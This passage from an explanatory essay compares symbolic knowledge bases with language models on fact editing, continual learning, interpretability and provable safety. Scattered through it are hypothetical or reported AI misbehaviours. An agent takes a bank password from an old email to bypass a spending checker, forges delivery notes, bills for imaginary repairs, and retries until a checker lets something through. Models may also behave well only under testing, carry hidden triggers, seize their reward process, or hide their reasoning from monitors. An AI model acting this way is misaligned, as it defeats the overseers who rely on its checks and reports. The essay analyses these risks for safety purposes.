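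In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a solution, which he called truth maintenance and later reason maintenance. The program records the statements the engine used to derive each new statement as the reason for it. When somebody withdraws "Mayor(Rosa, Milltown)", the program uses these records to find and withdraw "ChairsCouncil(Rosa, Milltown)", and then whatever depended on that, including the statement about the budget.

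A statement can have more than one reason. If Rosa is also the town treasurer, and treasurers may sign the budget, the conclusion that she may sign it stays. The program must withdraw two statements if their only support is each other, so it checks that every chain of reasons ends in something a person asserted. It also keeps its records of withdrawn statements. If a recount puts Rosa back in office, the program can restore them without repeating the deductions.

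### Deciding which statement to drop

Suppose instead that a clerk enters "Mayor(Leo, Milltown)" and forgets to remove the entry for Rosa. If the knowledge base also has the rule that a town has only one mayor, it now contains a contradiction. The recorded reasons trace it to the two entries and the rule. Logic implies only that these three statements cannot all be true, and dropping any one of them would remove the contradiction.

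The main theory of this problem is called AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes its three operations. Expansion adds a statement and removes nothing. Contraction removes a statement, together with enough others that it no longer follows. Revision adds a statement and keeps the result consistent, and it combines the other two:

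K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

Here K is the current set of beliefs and p is the new statement. To accept that Leo is mayor, the system first removes the belief that he is not, then adds the belief that he is.

The removal is the hard step. "Rosa is mayor" and "a town has only one mayor" together imply that Leo is not mayor, so the system must drop at least one of them. Its options are the largest sets of its beliefs that no longer have this implication. One set keeps "Rosa is mayor" and the other keeps the rule. A selection function picks the best set or sets, and the system retains whatever the picked sets have in common. Picking the set with the rule makes Leo the only mayor, while picking the set with Rosa gives Milltown two mayors. If the function picks both sets, the system loses both statements.

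All three results satisfy the theory's basic requirements, so choosing between them requires a ranking that logic doesn't supply. Gärdenfors called this ranking epistemic entrenchment and suggested that people should first give up the beliefs with the least explanatory power. A general rule usually explains more than a single fact, so the belief about Rosa would be dropped. That is correct here, but it would be wrong if Milltown had just introduced joint mayors.

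AGM always accepts the new statement, even if the clerk mistyped it. A variant called semi-revision accepts it only if it is worth more than the beliefs it contradicts.

AGM also works with the whole deductive closure, which can have strange results. In the encyclopedia's example, somebody believes that George is a mass murderer, and therefore a criminal. This person gives up both beliefs, then learns that George is a shoplifter, and therefore a criminal. AGM requires that putting a belief back restores everything lost with it, so the person must again believe that George is a mass murderer. This happens because the closure contained a conditional that nobody would bother to assert, "if George is a criminal, he is a mass murderer", and it survived the removal.

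Contracting only the stored assertions avoids this, but the result then depends on how somebody entered the facts. Two knowledge bases might both imply that Rosa is mayor and chairs the council. One stores these as two separate facts. The other stores that Rosa is mayor, and that she chairs the council if and only if she is mayor. Their deductive closures are identical, so by Dietterich's definition they have the same knowledge. After the correction, Rosa still chairs the council in the first knowledge base but not in the second.

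A knowledge base can avoid most of the problem for an office by storing the dates of each term. A statement that Rosa held the office from one date to another stays true after she leaves, so it can remain in the store beside the one about Leo.

### Editing a fact in the weights

A language model has no line about Milltown to replace. Its developers could train it further on the new fact, but every training step also shifts weights that other facts depend on. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues published ROME, a method that changes a single block of weights.

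ROME grew out of experiments to find where a model stores a fact. The researchers gave the model a prompt such as "The mayor of Milltown is" and scrambled the internal values for "Milltown", so it no longer answered "Rosa". They then restored the original values one place at a time. The places that brought the answer back tended to be in the middle layers, at the end of the subject's name.

ROME treats such a layer as a memory that looks things up. The layer receives a list of numbers k, the key, which represents Milltown. It multiplies k by a table of weights W to get another list v, the value, which carries information about the town. ROME searches for a new value v* that makes the model answer "Leo", then changes W so that k produces v*. In its simplest form, the change is

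W′ = W + (v* − v)kᵀ / (k·k),

where kᵀ is k written as a row and k·k is the sum of its squared entries. For any other key q, the layer's output changes by

(v* − v) × (k·q) / (k·k).

If k is (1, 0), a key of (0, 1) is unaffected, but a key of (0.6, 0.8) gets 60% of the change, even if it represents a town that held no election. ROME uses statistics from ordinary text to reduce this effect on common keys. Its successor, MEMIT, makes many edits at once and spreads them over several layers. A later method, AlphaEdit, removes the part of each change that would affect a sample of facts the editor wants to keep.

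The formula does not account for the consequences of an edit. If the model has separately learned that Rosa chairs the council, changing the mayor's name does not necessarily change that too. The edit also does not ensure a correct answer to "What office does Leo hold?", because that question begins with a different subject.

### Whether the consequences follow

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested this with 5,000 edits. One edit gave the musician Prince a false brother. The edited model should then name Prince as the brother's sibling. Because Prince founded Paisley Park Records, it should also mention the brother when asked about the siblings of the label's founder. It should still name Prince's sister Tyka and give the same answer as before about Prince's mother.

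Three editing methods, tried on five models, usually changed the intended fact but often failed to update other facts that follow from it. Larger models did better. Putting the new fact in the prompt and leaving the weights unchanged worked best, but still left many errors.

Newer tests have not shown that the problem is solved. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied 100 of these edits to models that do not write from left to right. MEMIT often failed to insert names longer than one token. A corrected version inserted many more of them, but it did no better on logical consequences for the edits where both versions had succeeded. Both scored 0.33 on one model and 0.50 on another, based on only nine and eight edits respectively.

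Edits can also change facts that have no logical connection to them. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) predicts this damage from how much a model's internal representations of two facts overlap. On average, its predictions correlated 62.2% better with the observed effects than those of an earlier measure based on training gradients. The arithmetic for overlapping keys would lead us to expect this link between overlap and damage.

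Even the edited fact is less reliable than early tests suggested. Those tests reported success rates of about 96%. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, collected 19,249 ordinary questions, used six methods to correct a model's wrong answers, and then asked those questions again. On a version of Llama 2, the edited answers were right 38.5% of the time on average, and 58.5% with ROME.

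The older tests fed the model the correct answer piece by piece as it answered, so an early mistake could not lead to others. They also cut the output off at the length of the correct answer, so they missed any errors after that point. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, an edited model replied "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. On Llama 3, ROME's score fell from 95% to 48% when the model had to stop by itself.

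### Training on documents about a changed world

Another method trains the model on many invented documents in which the new fact is true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compares this method with AlphaEdit and with persuasive prompts, using 24 false facts and a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights. For each fact, another language model wrote news articles, textbook chapters and other texts. The training data combined 40,000 of these texts with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

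One false fact was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To see whether it had spread to other tasks, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast its ovens wear out. They also told the model that it had been trained on something false, and had a second model argue against the false fact for four turns.

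AlphaEdit did badly throughout. The prompted model used the false fact in related tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. The model trained on documents used the fact and usually defended it. A reasoning model trained this way mostly kept the false belief when told to think critically for longer.

Plausibility made a large difference. A model trained to accept that gravity weakens with the cube of distance rather than the square used the false law in physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text.

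The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the model's internal values to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. The classifiers caught most of the falsehoods, but missed every false event dated after the model's original training and three of the five dated just before it. A change of mayor is an event of this kind, so document training would probably work for Milltown. But changing one fact takes tens of thousands of documents, and the method implants a false election result just as well as a true one.

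### One correction after another

A useful system has to keep up with changes of mayor in thousands of towns. After 1,000 edits in a row with the methods that Yang and colleagues tested, models correctly answered an average of about 9% of questions about the edited facts, and 0.1% with ROME. A form of fine-tuning (further training) did best, at 40.5%, but left only about 9% of the answers to unrelated questions intact. GRACE kept all of those answers intact but got only about 2% of the corrections right.

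Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting, and first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago (Transformer, *Teaching AI to learn*). O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues studied it with invented facts, such as a metal that melts when cooled below −10°C (*Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, 2026). They trained 20 facts, one after another, into a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights. Some runs used only the bare statement of each fact in two formats, while others used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences.

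At the end, the model trained on bare statements answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly, against 46% for the model trained on varied examples. A further experiment separated the effect of how a fact was first trained from the effect of the ten facts that came after it:

| Training of the first fact | Ten later facts as bare statements | Ten later facts with varied examples |
|---|---|---|
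| Bare statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Training the first fact carefully therefore gave it no lasting protection. Whether the model retained it depended on later training, whereas an assertion in a knowledge base stays unchanged however carelessly someone enters the next one. O'Neill and colleagues note that bare statements also moved the weights further, which may explain part of the difference.

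The model's weights still partly retained the forgotten facts. Even when the model failed every question about a fact, it kept about 69% of the extra probability that training had given to the original sentence. In 69% of its wrong answers, the model gave something from a later fact, as if it had answered a question about Milltown's mayor by naming the mayor of the last town in the list.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested a version of Qwen3 with 8 billion weights on facts that changed in Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, and on facts that stayed the same. One method tried to protect old knowledge by training the model to stay close to its earlier version, but the score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, did better, but raised the score on changed facts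 by an average of only 1.6 points out of 100.

### Supplying the fact as text

A program can also give the model the new fact to read, without changing the weights. In retrieval, the program searches a collection of documents for passages related to each question and adds them to the prompt. It often finds them by turning the question and each passage into a list of numbers and choosing the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. To correct the name of Milltown's mayor, somebody replaces one document.

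Agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps, can also write such text themselves. An agent might save "Leo is now mayor; send the invoice to him" to a file at the end of one task and read the file before the next. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tested ACE, a system that maintains a playbook of advice and adds, keeps or drops entries as it gains experience. On three-step tasks in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message, the playbook raised the success rate from 32.4% to 46.5%.

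A model can usually do more with a fact in its prompt than with one in its weights. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared the two using the same texts and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model was almost always right about reversed facts on the invented celebrities from the reversal curse research when the whole collection of texts was in its prompt, and almost always wrong after training on it.

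Lampinen and colleagues also disguised a set of real facts about animals and objects with made-up words. For example, "dogs are mammals" became "gruds are abmes" and "mammals are warm-blooded" became "abmes are rony", from which the model should conclude that gruds are rony. Putting the text in the prompt again worked better than training on it, though by a smaller margin. Neither method did well on categories for which the text gave only one fact.

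The researchers closed most of the gap by having a model read the text, write out rewordings and conclusions, and train on those as well. An inference engine that works forwards does something similar when it stores what it derives, but it can also record the reasons for each conclusion. The weights contain no such record, so if a developer trains in "Rosa signs the budget" as a conclusion, nothing marks it for removal when Rosa leaves office.

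A model does not always use a fact supplied in its prompt. In the experiments by O'Neill and colleagues, the original model had the relevant fact in its prompt but still got about one in six questions wrong when the questions required applying the fact or combining it with other knowledge. Across all kinds of question, 9% of its answers were wrong even under lenient grading. After 20 rounds of training on varied examples, the model answered 77% of questions correctly when a fact it had been trained on was put back in the prompt. These are small models, and larger ones may do better.

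Models can also give too much weight to what they read. The LessWrong essay *When Memories Get Good* reports that Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up a note about an apple when it was irrelevant, while Claude ignored it. This is one person's experience, but it shows why a longer file of notes is not always better.

Retrieved text can conflict too. If a document naming Rosa is still in the collection, the program may retrieve it instead of the new one, or retrieve both. If it retrieves both, the model's answer may follow either, and no selection function specifies in advance which.

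### Does writing a note count as learning?

Suppose an agent writes in its notes that Leo is mayor and correctly names the mayor the next day, though its weights haven't changed. In 2025 and 2026, researchers and investors disagreed about whether this is continual learning, the ability to keep gaining knowledge and skill after training.

*Why We Need Continual Learning*, from the venture capital firm a16z, argues that a model's notes are "external props" and that a model whose weights stay fixed has formed no memory. It compares language models to Leonard Shelby in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on photographs and tattooed notes. Jessy Lin of the startup Engram likewise argues, in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, that new knowledge should go deep into the weights, as it does in the original training. Lin's company is trying to build models that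 never stop training, and both a16z and Sequoia invest in AI, so none of them is neutral.

*Are we in a continual learning overhang?*, another LessWrong essay, argues that language models have memories far beyond any human's but cannot accumulate knowledge from experience. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also gave this inability as his first reason for expecting human-level AI later than many people at the leading labs did.

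Others count the whole system, including its notes, when judging whether an agent has learned. *Continual Learning in Token Space* argues that agents can learn by managing their own text. They could use idle time to find contradictions in their notes and draw general lessons from particular experiences, and they could rewrite their own instructions. The article also expects future agents to learn by updating their weights. *When Memories Get Good* predicts that ordinary improvements in note-keeping and reading long prompts will make learning through text quite useful during 2026 and 2027.

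*Position: Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* takes a middle view and proposes separate memory modules that combine learning in the weights with learning from the prompt.

As with the grandmaster, part of the disagreement is about where to draw the system's boundary. The network alone learned nothing from the note about Leo, but the network and its file together learned by being told, much as MRS did when somebody typed in that Homer was a man. The *Memento* comparison assumes that the system is only the network. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* uses both boundaries. Its test accepts any change that makes the system more competent, including an edited prompt, but the paper describes the poor results of prompts as a call for "actual learning".

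Experiments can settle the remaining disagreement, which is about what notes can do. For single facts, the evidence favours text over weights. The first version of *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (O'Neill et al., 2026) concluded that "the reliable channel is context rather than the weights" when facts must combine or survive later changes. The revised abstract omits that sentence, but the measurements behind the conclusion are much the same.

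For skills, the case for changing the weights is stronger. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, a method that rewrites the model's instructions gained almost 40 points on financial questions, then lost nearly all of that gain when the model moved on to biology. The method that trained the model to stay close to its earlier version finished at or above its starting level on all three subjects. On the Wikipedia facts, rewriting the instructions brought the largest gains on changed facts, but the score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26.

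So a system can forget without any change to its weights, because an agent that rewrites one page of instructions can overwrite what was useful before. Keeping the old page would prevent this, but then the system has to find the right page for each task. That comparison did not include retrieval among its eight methods, so it doesn't show how well a large, searchable set of notes would have done.

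## What each kind of system offers for safety

People who rely on an AI system may want to read the knowledge it contains, trace why it gave an answer, predict what it will do, and prove that it will stay within some limit. The systems described so far differ in how well they allow each of these.

| System | Reading what it holds | Tracing an answer | Predicting what it will do | Proving a limit |
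|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small deductive database (MRS) | Every line | To the assertions used | Its answers follow from the assertions | Often possible |
| Soybean rules from examples (AQ11) | Every rule | To a rule and its score | Fixed once training ends | Possible, since the rules are few and fixed |
| Cyc | Each assertion, but not everything that follows | To the assertions used and their sources | Depends partly on time limits | Hard, because most rules have exceptions |
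| Parser with frequency hints | Facts and counts | To a sentence, if the program records it | Fixed by the grammar and the counts | Each stored fact matches a parse the grammar allows |
| NELL | Every belief | To web pages and phrases | Hard to say what it will add next | New beliefs cannot break the built-in constraints |
| Language model | Partly, with special tools | Partly | Mainly by testing | Rarely possible for the network itself |

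A readable store helps less as it grows, and even less when a program fills it by itself.

### Tracing an answer to its premises

*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) lists 16 abilities that a trustworthy AI needs, beginning with explanation. A user should be able to keep asking "why?" until the answers reach basic facts, and to find out where each fact came from. Cyc can do this because it records the source of every assertion and the chain of rules it used. A user can therefore find a doubtful rule and dispute it.

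An explanation can also give people something new to test. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, Cycorp used databases that linked patients' genetic mutations to their diseases. Statistics alone produced many unreliable correlations, so Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could account for each one. One chain led from a mutation through a nearby gene, a protein and a chemical reaction to early-onset osteoporosis. It also implied that the patient would have slightly raised levels of active vitamin D, which the researchers could check in the patient database.

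Lenat and Marcus call the result an argument, not a proof, because most of Cyc's rules hold only by default. Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. If each step is 99% reliable and the errors are independent, all hundred steps hold only 37% of the time. A full trace lets a reader look for the weak steps, though it doesn't make the argument sounder.

A language model can write out its reasons too, but those reasons may not be what produced the answer. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy. They found 132 cases, mostly among the smallest models, in which a model went wrong while carrying out a simple procedure on text. In 42 of these, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer.

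### Reading a large store

At ten seconds each, reading Cyc's roughly 30 million assertions would take about 40 working years. That would cover only what people had entered. Lenat and Marcus estimate that one step of reasoning could add tens of billions of conclusions, and a few more steps could add trillions of trillions.

Most people cannot read Cyc, because it is proprietary. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests this may be why Cyc has had little influence on other AI research.

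Cyc's answers are also harder to predict than those of MRS. Adding a fact to MRS never removes a conclusion, but in Cyc it can. Lenat and Marcus give the example of Fred, a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. There is an argument that he speaks Spanish at home, because most Spaniards do, and an argument that he speaks Basque, because most people in Vitoria do. Cyc prefers the argument about Vitoria because it concerns a narrower group. A person who checked the answer before somebody entered the rule about Vitoria would have got a different one. (In reality most people in Vitoria speak Spanish at home. Anyone who knows the city can spot the false premise, because the argument is written out.)

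### Proving that a system stays within a limit

Suppose Milltown's council lets an AI agent pay its bills but wants to spend no more than $50,000 a month. The council puts a small program between the agent and the bank. The program keeps a running total of the month's payments and sends a new one only if the total would stay at or below $50,000.

The proof is short. The total starts each month at $0, which is within the limit. If the total is within the limit before a payment, it is still within the limit afterwards, because the program sends only payments that keep it there. So the total never exceeds $50,000, whatever the agent proposes or is trying to achieve.

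*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving AI systems guarantees of this kind. The approach needs a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A verifier then certifies that the system meets the specification in every situation the world model allows, or puts an upper bound on the probability that it does not. In Milltown, the specification is the spending limit, the world model describes how payments change the total, and the verifier can be any program that checks the two steps of the proof.

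Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose building such checks into software and hardware. A program would carry a proof that it meets its specification, and chips would run only programs that have one. A machine that makes DNA would fill only orders that came with a proof of safety. The scheme relies on proofs being far easier to check than to find. Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof, because even a very intelligent system cannot prove something false.

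Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into four tasks: discovering the necessary knowledge and algorithms, writing the specification, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. They want people to keep control of the specification, with help from AI. In 2023, they considered writing the code and proving it correct the hardest tasks. People had done both for a whole operating-system kernel, seL4, but only with enormous effort.

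By 2026, AI had made proofs much easier to produce. The best result that Tegmark and Omohundro could cite was a 2022 program that proved 82.6% of the theorems in the MetaMath library. Kelly and colleagues can cite formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and a Lean formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis.

Mathematics, however, has precise definitions. An AI system that acts in the world needs a definition of harm and a model of its surroundings, and a better theorem prover provides neither. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" and "cause" are hard to formalise, and suggest using several specifications because any single one may be inadequate.

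### Names that promise too much

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) criticised researchers who called part of a program UNDERSTAND or GOAL and then took the name as evidence of what it did. He called such names "wishful mnemonics" and suggested a neutral name such as G0034, so that researchers would have to show from the program itself that it understood anything.

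A safety check can have the same fault. If Milltown's program contains the rule "send a payment only if Safe(payment)", the protection depends on how somebody defined "Safe". If it means only that the amount is small, the name will reassure people even though the rule would allow a small fraudulent payment.

An audit requires the people who enter the statements and the people who read them to use each symbol in the same way. The program doesn't have to understand the symbols. For example, a rule about approved suppliers works as intended if the list contains the suppliers that the council approved, even though the program treats "approved" as just a string of letters.

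In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, John Wentworth extends McDermott's point to whole models. One standard example is a diagram in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make the pavement wet and therefore slippery. The calculations don't depend on the labels that make the diagram look easy to understand. With different labels, the same mathematics could describe how room temperature and exercise affect sleep. Wentworth argues that interpreting a model means connecting its parts to things in the world. By that standard, a node labelled "tree" is no easier to check than an unlabelled neuron, and the label may mislead people into thinking they have checked it.

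This happened in NELL, where the category for baked goods kept its name while the program filled it with browser cookies and then computer files. Someone who read only the list of categories would not have noticed the error.

A reviewer of Wentworth's post accepts the argument but objects to the title, because a model that solves a problem with five unlabelled parts is easier to interpret than one that needs 5,000. The difference stops mattering only when both models are enormous, say a trillion parts against a quadrillion. The reviewer would have preferred a title saying that logical systems can be "giant inscrutable messes too".

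It also matters who applied the labels. In Cyc, a person chose each name and decided which statements to make with it, so the name is some evidence of what the statements mean. In a store that a program filled, the name shows only what the designers hoped the program would put there. Wentworth's argument is therefore much stronger against large learned models than against a few hundred rules that people wrote and tested.

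### The gap between the proof and the world

If Milltown's agent finds the bank password in an old email and pays a supplier directly, the council could spend more than $50,000 even though the proof contains no mistake. The proof applies only if every payment goes through the checking program, and this one doesn't.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that anyone can prove a real general AI safe. He points out that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Some of Tegmark and Omohundro's safeguards also depend on cryptographic signatures, which are secure only if certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, and nobody has proved that they are.

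Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model should include every effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, allow for more possibilities than will occur. Milltown's model could assume that the agent can use any password it can read. The proof would then fail until the council moved the password somewhere safer, so attempting the proof would expose a real weakness. But this works only for dangers that somebody thought to include in the model.

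*On Controllability of AI* also quotes Goertzel's view that it is probably impossible to prove anything interesting about an extremely complex system. Tegmark and Omohundro partly agree, since they consider the inside of a language model "far too messy" for easy verification. They expect the programs that carry proofs to be mostly ordinary code, which neural networks would help people discover and write. The council's proof avoids the problem similarly, because it is about the small checking program, not the agent.

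### Whether a safer design can compete

A safe system prevents little harm if everyone uses a more capable one instead. Lenat and Marcus admit that Cyc often has too little knowledge and reasons too slowly for the task, while chatbots can talk about almost anything at conversational speed.

Tegmark and Omohundro would solve this by regulation. Developers of powerful AI would have to supply proofs that it is safe, just as drug companies have to show that a medicine is safe before selling it. Chip manufacturers would build the check for these proofs into their chips. A country can keep unapproved medicines out of its own pharmacies, but this plan needs a worldwide standard, because a single large chip manufacturer outside the scheme could supply everyone who wanted to avoid the check.

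Dalrymple and colleagues note that aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices already have to meet strict safety standards, and argue that AI with safety guarantees could remain competitive. There is good evidence for this in narrow cases. According to Tegmark and Omohundro, engineers were by 2000 routinely using automatic provers to check chip designs and critical software. Such checks make commercial sense when mistakes are expensive and the specification is short. It is unknown whether they would make commercial sense for a general assistant, since nobody has built one with such guarantees.

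### What testing can measure

Unlike the symbolic systems above, a single language model can read an invoice, write a program and discuss soybean diseases without anyone having written rules for these tasks. Developers can measure how well it does each task by testing it, without understanding how it works.

Tests support only limited conclusions, however. A self-driving car must travel about three million miles without needing its test driver before we can be 95% confident that it fails less than once per million miles. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that one million such miles would show that the failure rate is probably below this level, but a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of completing a million miles without a failure. They also point out that test results may stop applying if other drivers begin to behave differently around such cars. A model might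 also detect that it is being tested and behave well only then, they add, or somebody might have planted a hidden trigger that testers have almost no chance of finding.

*Humanity's First Exam* measures how consistent models are on easy tasks. Kelly and colleagues wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try. The researchers also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. The same five models averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

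GPT-6.2 Astra was wrong on 2.2% of single tries. If those errors had been spread at random, it would have given all 16 correct answers in only about 70% of groups. It did better because it nearly always failed on the same few questions. A tester who asked one of them would notice the problem at once, but a tester who asked a similar question probably would not. When one of the twelve best models made any mistake in a group, it usually got the other three questions right every time.

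These figures exaggerate how often models fail in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and they allowed no tools. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly. About three-quarters of the models' wrong answers came from misreading images, which none of the symbolic systems above could read.

Given enough time, an inference engine returns the same answer to the same query on every run, and changing "Alice" to "Ann" throughout the knowledge base does not affect its reasoning. A person can establish this by examining the engine, but must to some extent test a language model again on each new wording.

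### Looking inside a network

Interpretability researchers try to understand a neural network by examining its internal parts, which would reduce the need to rely on testing. A single neuron often seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars, so many researchers concluded that they first had to separate the concepts mixed together in each neuron.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that most neurons are understandable as they are. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. An automated study in 2023 had found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Some jobs that seem unrelated have a common origin. For example, one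 neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

The essay calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Other evidence supports the general claim. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. They also found that making a model recall a fact incorrectly usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

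The facts in a network may therefore be partly readable, but not in the way a line in MRS is. One neuron in a Llama model contributes "John" for both the writer of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking program John the Ripper. To find out what the model has learned about either, a researcher has to combine the contributions of many such neurons.

Size is a problem here too, as it was for logical models, because a person may understand each neuron and still be unable to follow what many of them do together. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) showed that one model could predict text almost as well using only the most active 8% of certain neurons at each step. But *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied a similar test to 23 models and found that the number of neurons needed rose with the size of the model. The largest Gemma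 3 model needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest did, but about twenty times as many.

In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to explain networks completely. The team now focuses on safety work that can be useful within about 18 months, such as investigating why a model misbehaved (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier (Nanda, Engels and colleagues 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

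Lindsey says the work is urgent partly because developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, and newer models can do more of that reasoning without writing it down. Tools that translate a network's internal activity into text can help. Anthropic already uses some in its monitoring, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

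Researchers can also use such tools to find safety measures that do not work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested methods meant to make models forget dangerous knowledge about computer security, and most seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. By contrast, when someone withdraws a fact and its consequences from a knowledge base, anyone can search it to confirm that they are gone.

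### Letting one system propose and another check

A system can combine a language model's breadth with a symbolic program's reliability. The model proposes an answer or action, and the program accepts or rejects it. Milltown's payment system works this way, and so does an AI that writes proofs for Lean. The benefit is that the program applies the same rule whether a bad proposal results from a hallucination, a misread invoice or a deliberate attempt to steal.

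Checkers differ in how they treat a statement they can neither prove nor disprove. Lean accepts only what somebody has proved, so many true statements don't pass. Lenat and Marcus suggest using Cyc to reject a language model's false statements, and that check would pass any statement the knowledge base didn't contradict. It could reject the claim that a man was in two places at once, but it would catch few invented birthdays, which are typical of hallucinations about rare facts, because a wrong date doesn't contradict common sense.

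Using Cyc in this way also requires translating English into its formal language. When Cycorp's staff asked GPT-3 to translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris, the formula looked almost right at first, but it listed a date as the thing doing the touching. Newer models translate far better, but any remaining error can still cause the checker to approve a different statement from the one the user will read.

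The most serious remaining risk is a wrong specification. The council's rule limits the total but doesn't require suppliers to do any work, so the agent could follow it and still spend the whole $50,000 on invoices for imaginary repairs. If the council adds a rule that every invoice needs a delivery note, the agent might write the note itself. Dalrymple and colleagues note that researchers have repeatedly seen current AI systems exploit such gaps between what people specified and what they wanted.

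Repeated attempts make such gaps more dangerous. Suppose a checker catches 95% of harmful proposals, and the agent may revise a rejected proposal and try again. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 attempts will succeed. This can happen even if the agent intends no harm, because a program that keeps trying until something passes will tend to find whatever the specification left out. The council could limit the number of attempts and have a person look at the rejected ones.

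The checker also depends on accurate facts. If the list of approved suppliers is out of date, or contains an entry taken from a misread sentence, the program will apply a sound rule to a false premise. And if a language model helped write the specification, the specification may omit the same danger that the model later misses when proposing an action.

### Facts and aims

None of these ways of acquiring facts determines what a system will try to do with them. Two copies of a planning program could have the same knowledge base about Milltown's suppliers, prices and budget rules but different goals, one to get the roads repaired cheaply and the other to send as much money as possible to one supplier. Both would give the same answers to every factual question about the town. A language model can likewise learn how fraud works from its training text, whether it goes on to detect fraud or commit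 it.

In a symbolic planner, the goal may at least be written as a line that people can read, such as the traveller's goal of getting to the airport in McCarthy's advice taker. Lenat and Marcus similarly want everyone affected by an AI's ethical principles to be able to inspect them. But they expect such principles to conflict, as when a doctor has to hurt a patient to reset a dislocated shoulder, and they do not expect people ever to agree on a single set.

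A neural network's aim is harder to find, because training rewards behaviour without writing an explicit goal into the weights. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a system might not adopt the intended goal even if its developers specified it correctly. A model rewarded for helpful answers might learn to be helpful, or it might learn to get the reward by any means that works, including taking control of the process that assigns it. Models with these different goals could behave identically throughout training, as long as being helpful remained the easiest way to earn the reward.

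## Whether the symbols refer to anything

In the small knowledge base about Socrates and Homer, somebody could replace "Man" with p17, "Mortal" with q4 and "Homer" with c9:

```
Before                                      After
for every x: if Man(x), then Mortal(x)      for every x: if p17(x), then q4(x)
Man(Homer)                                  p17(c9)
Derived: Mortal(Homer)                      Derived: q4(c9)
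```

If each symbol gets its own new name and keeps it throughout, the inference engine still draws every inference. It derives "q4(c9)" just as it derived "Mortal(Homer)", because it only checks which symbols match.

The renamed version can also describe arithmetic. If p17 stands for "prime number greater than 2", q4 for "odd number" and c9 for 7, both assertions and the conclusion are true. The logic alone therefore does not determine whether the knowledge base is about a Greek poet or about numbers. Something else has to connect the symbols to what they stand for, and researchers call that connection grounding.

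### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

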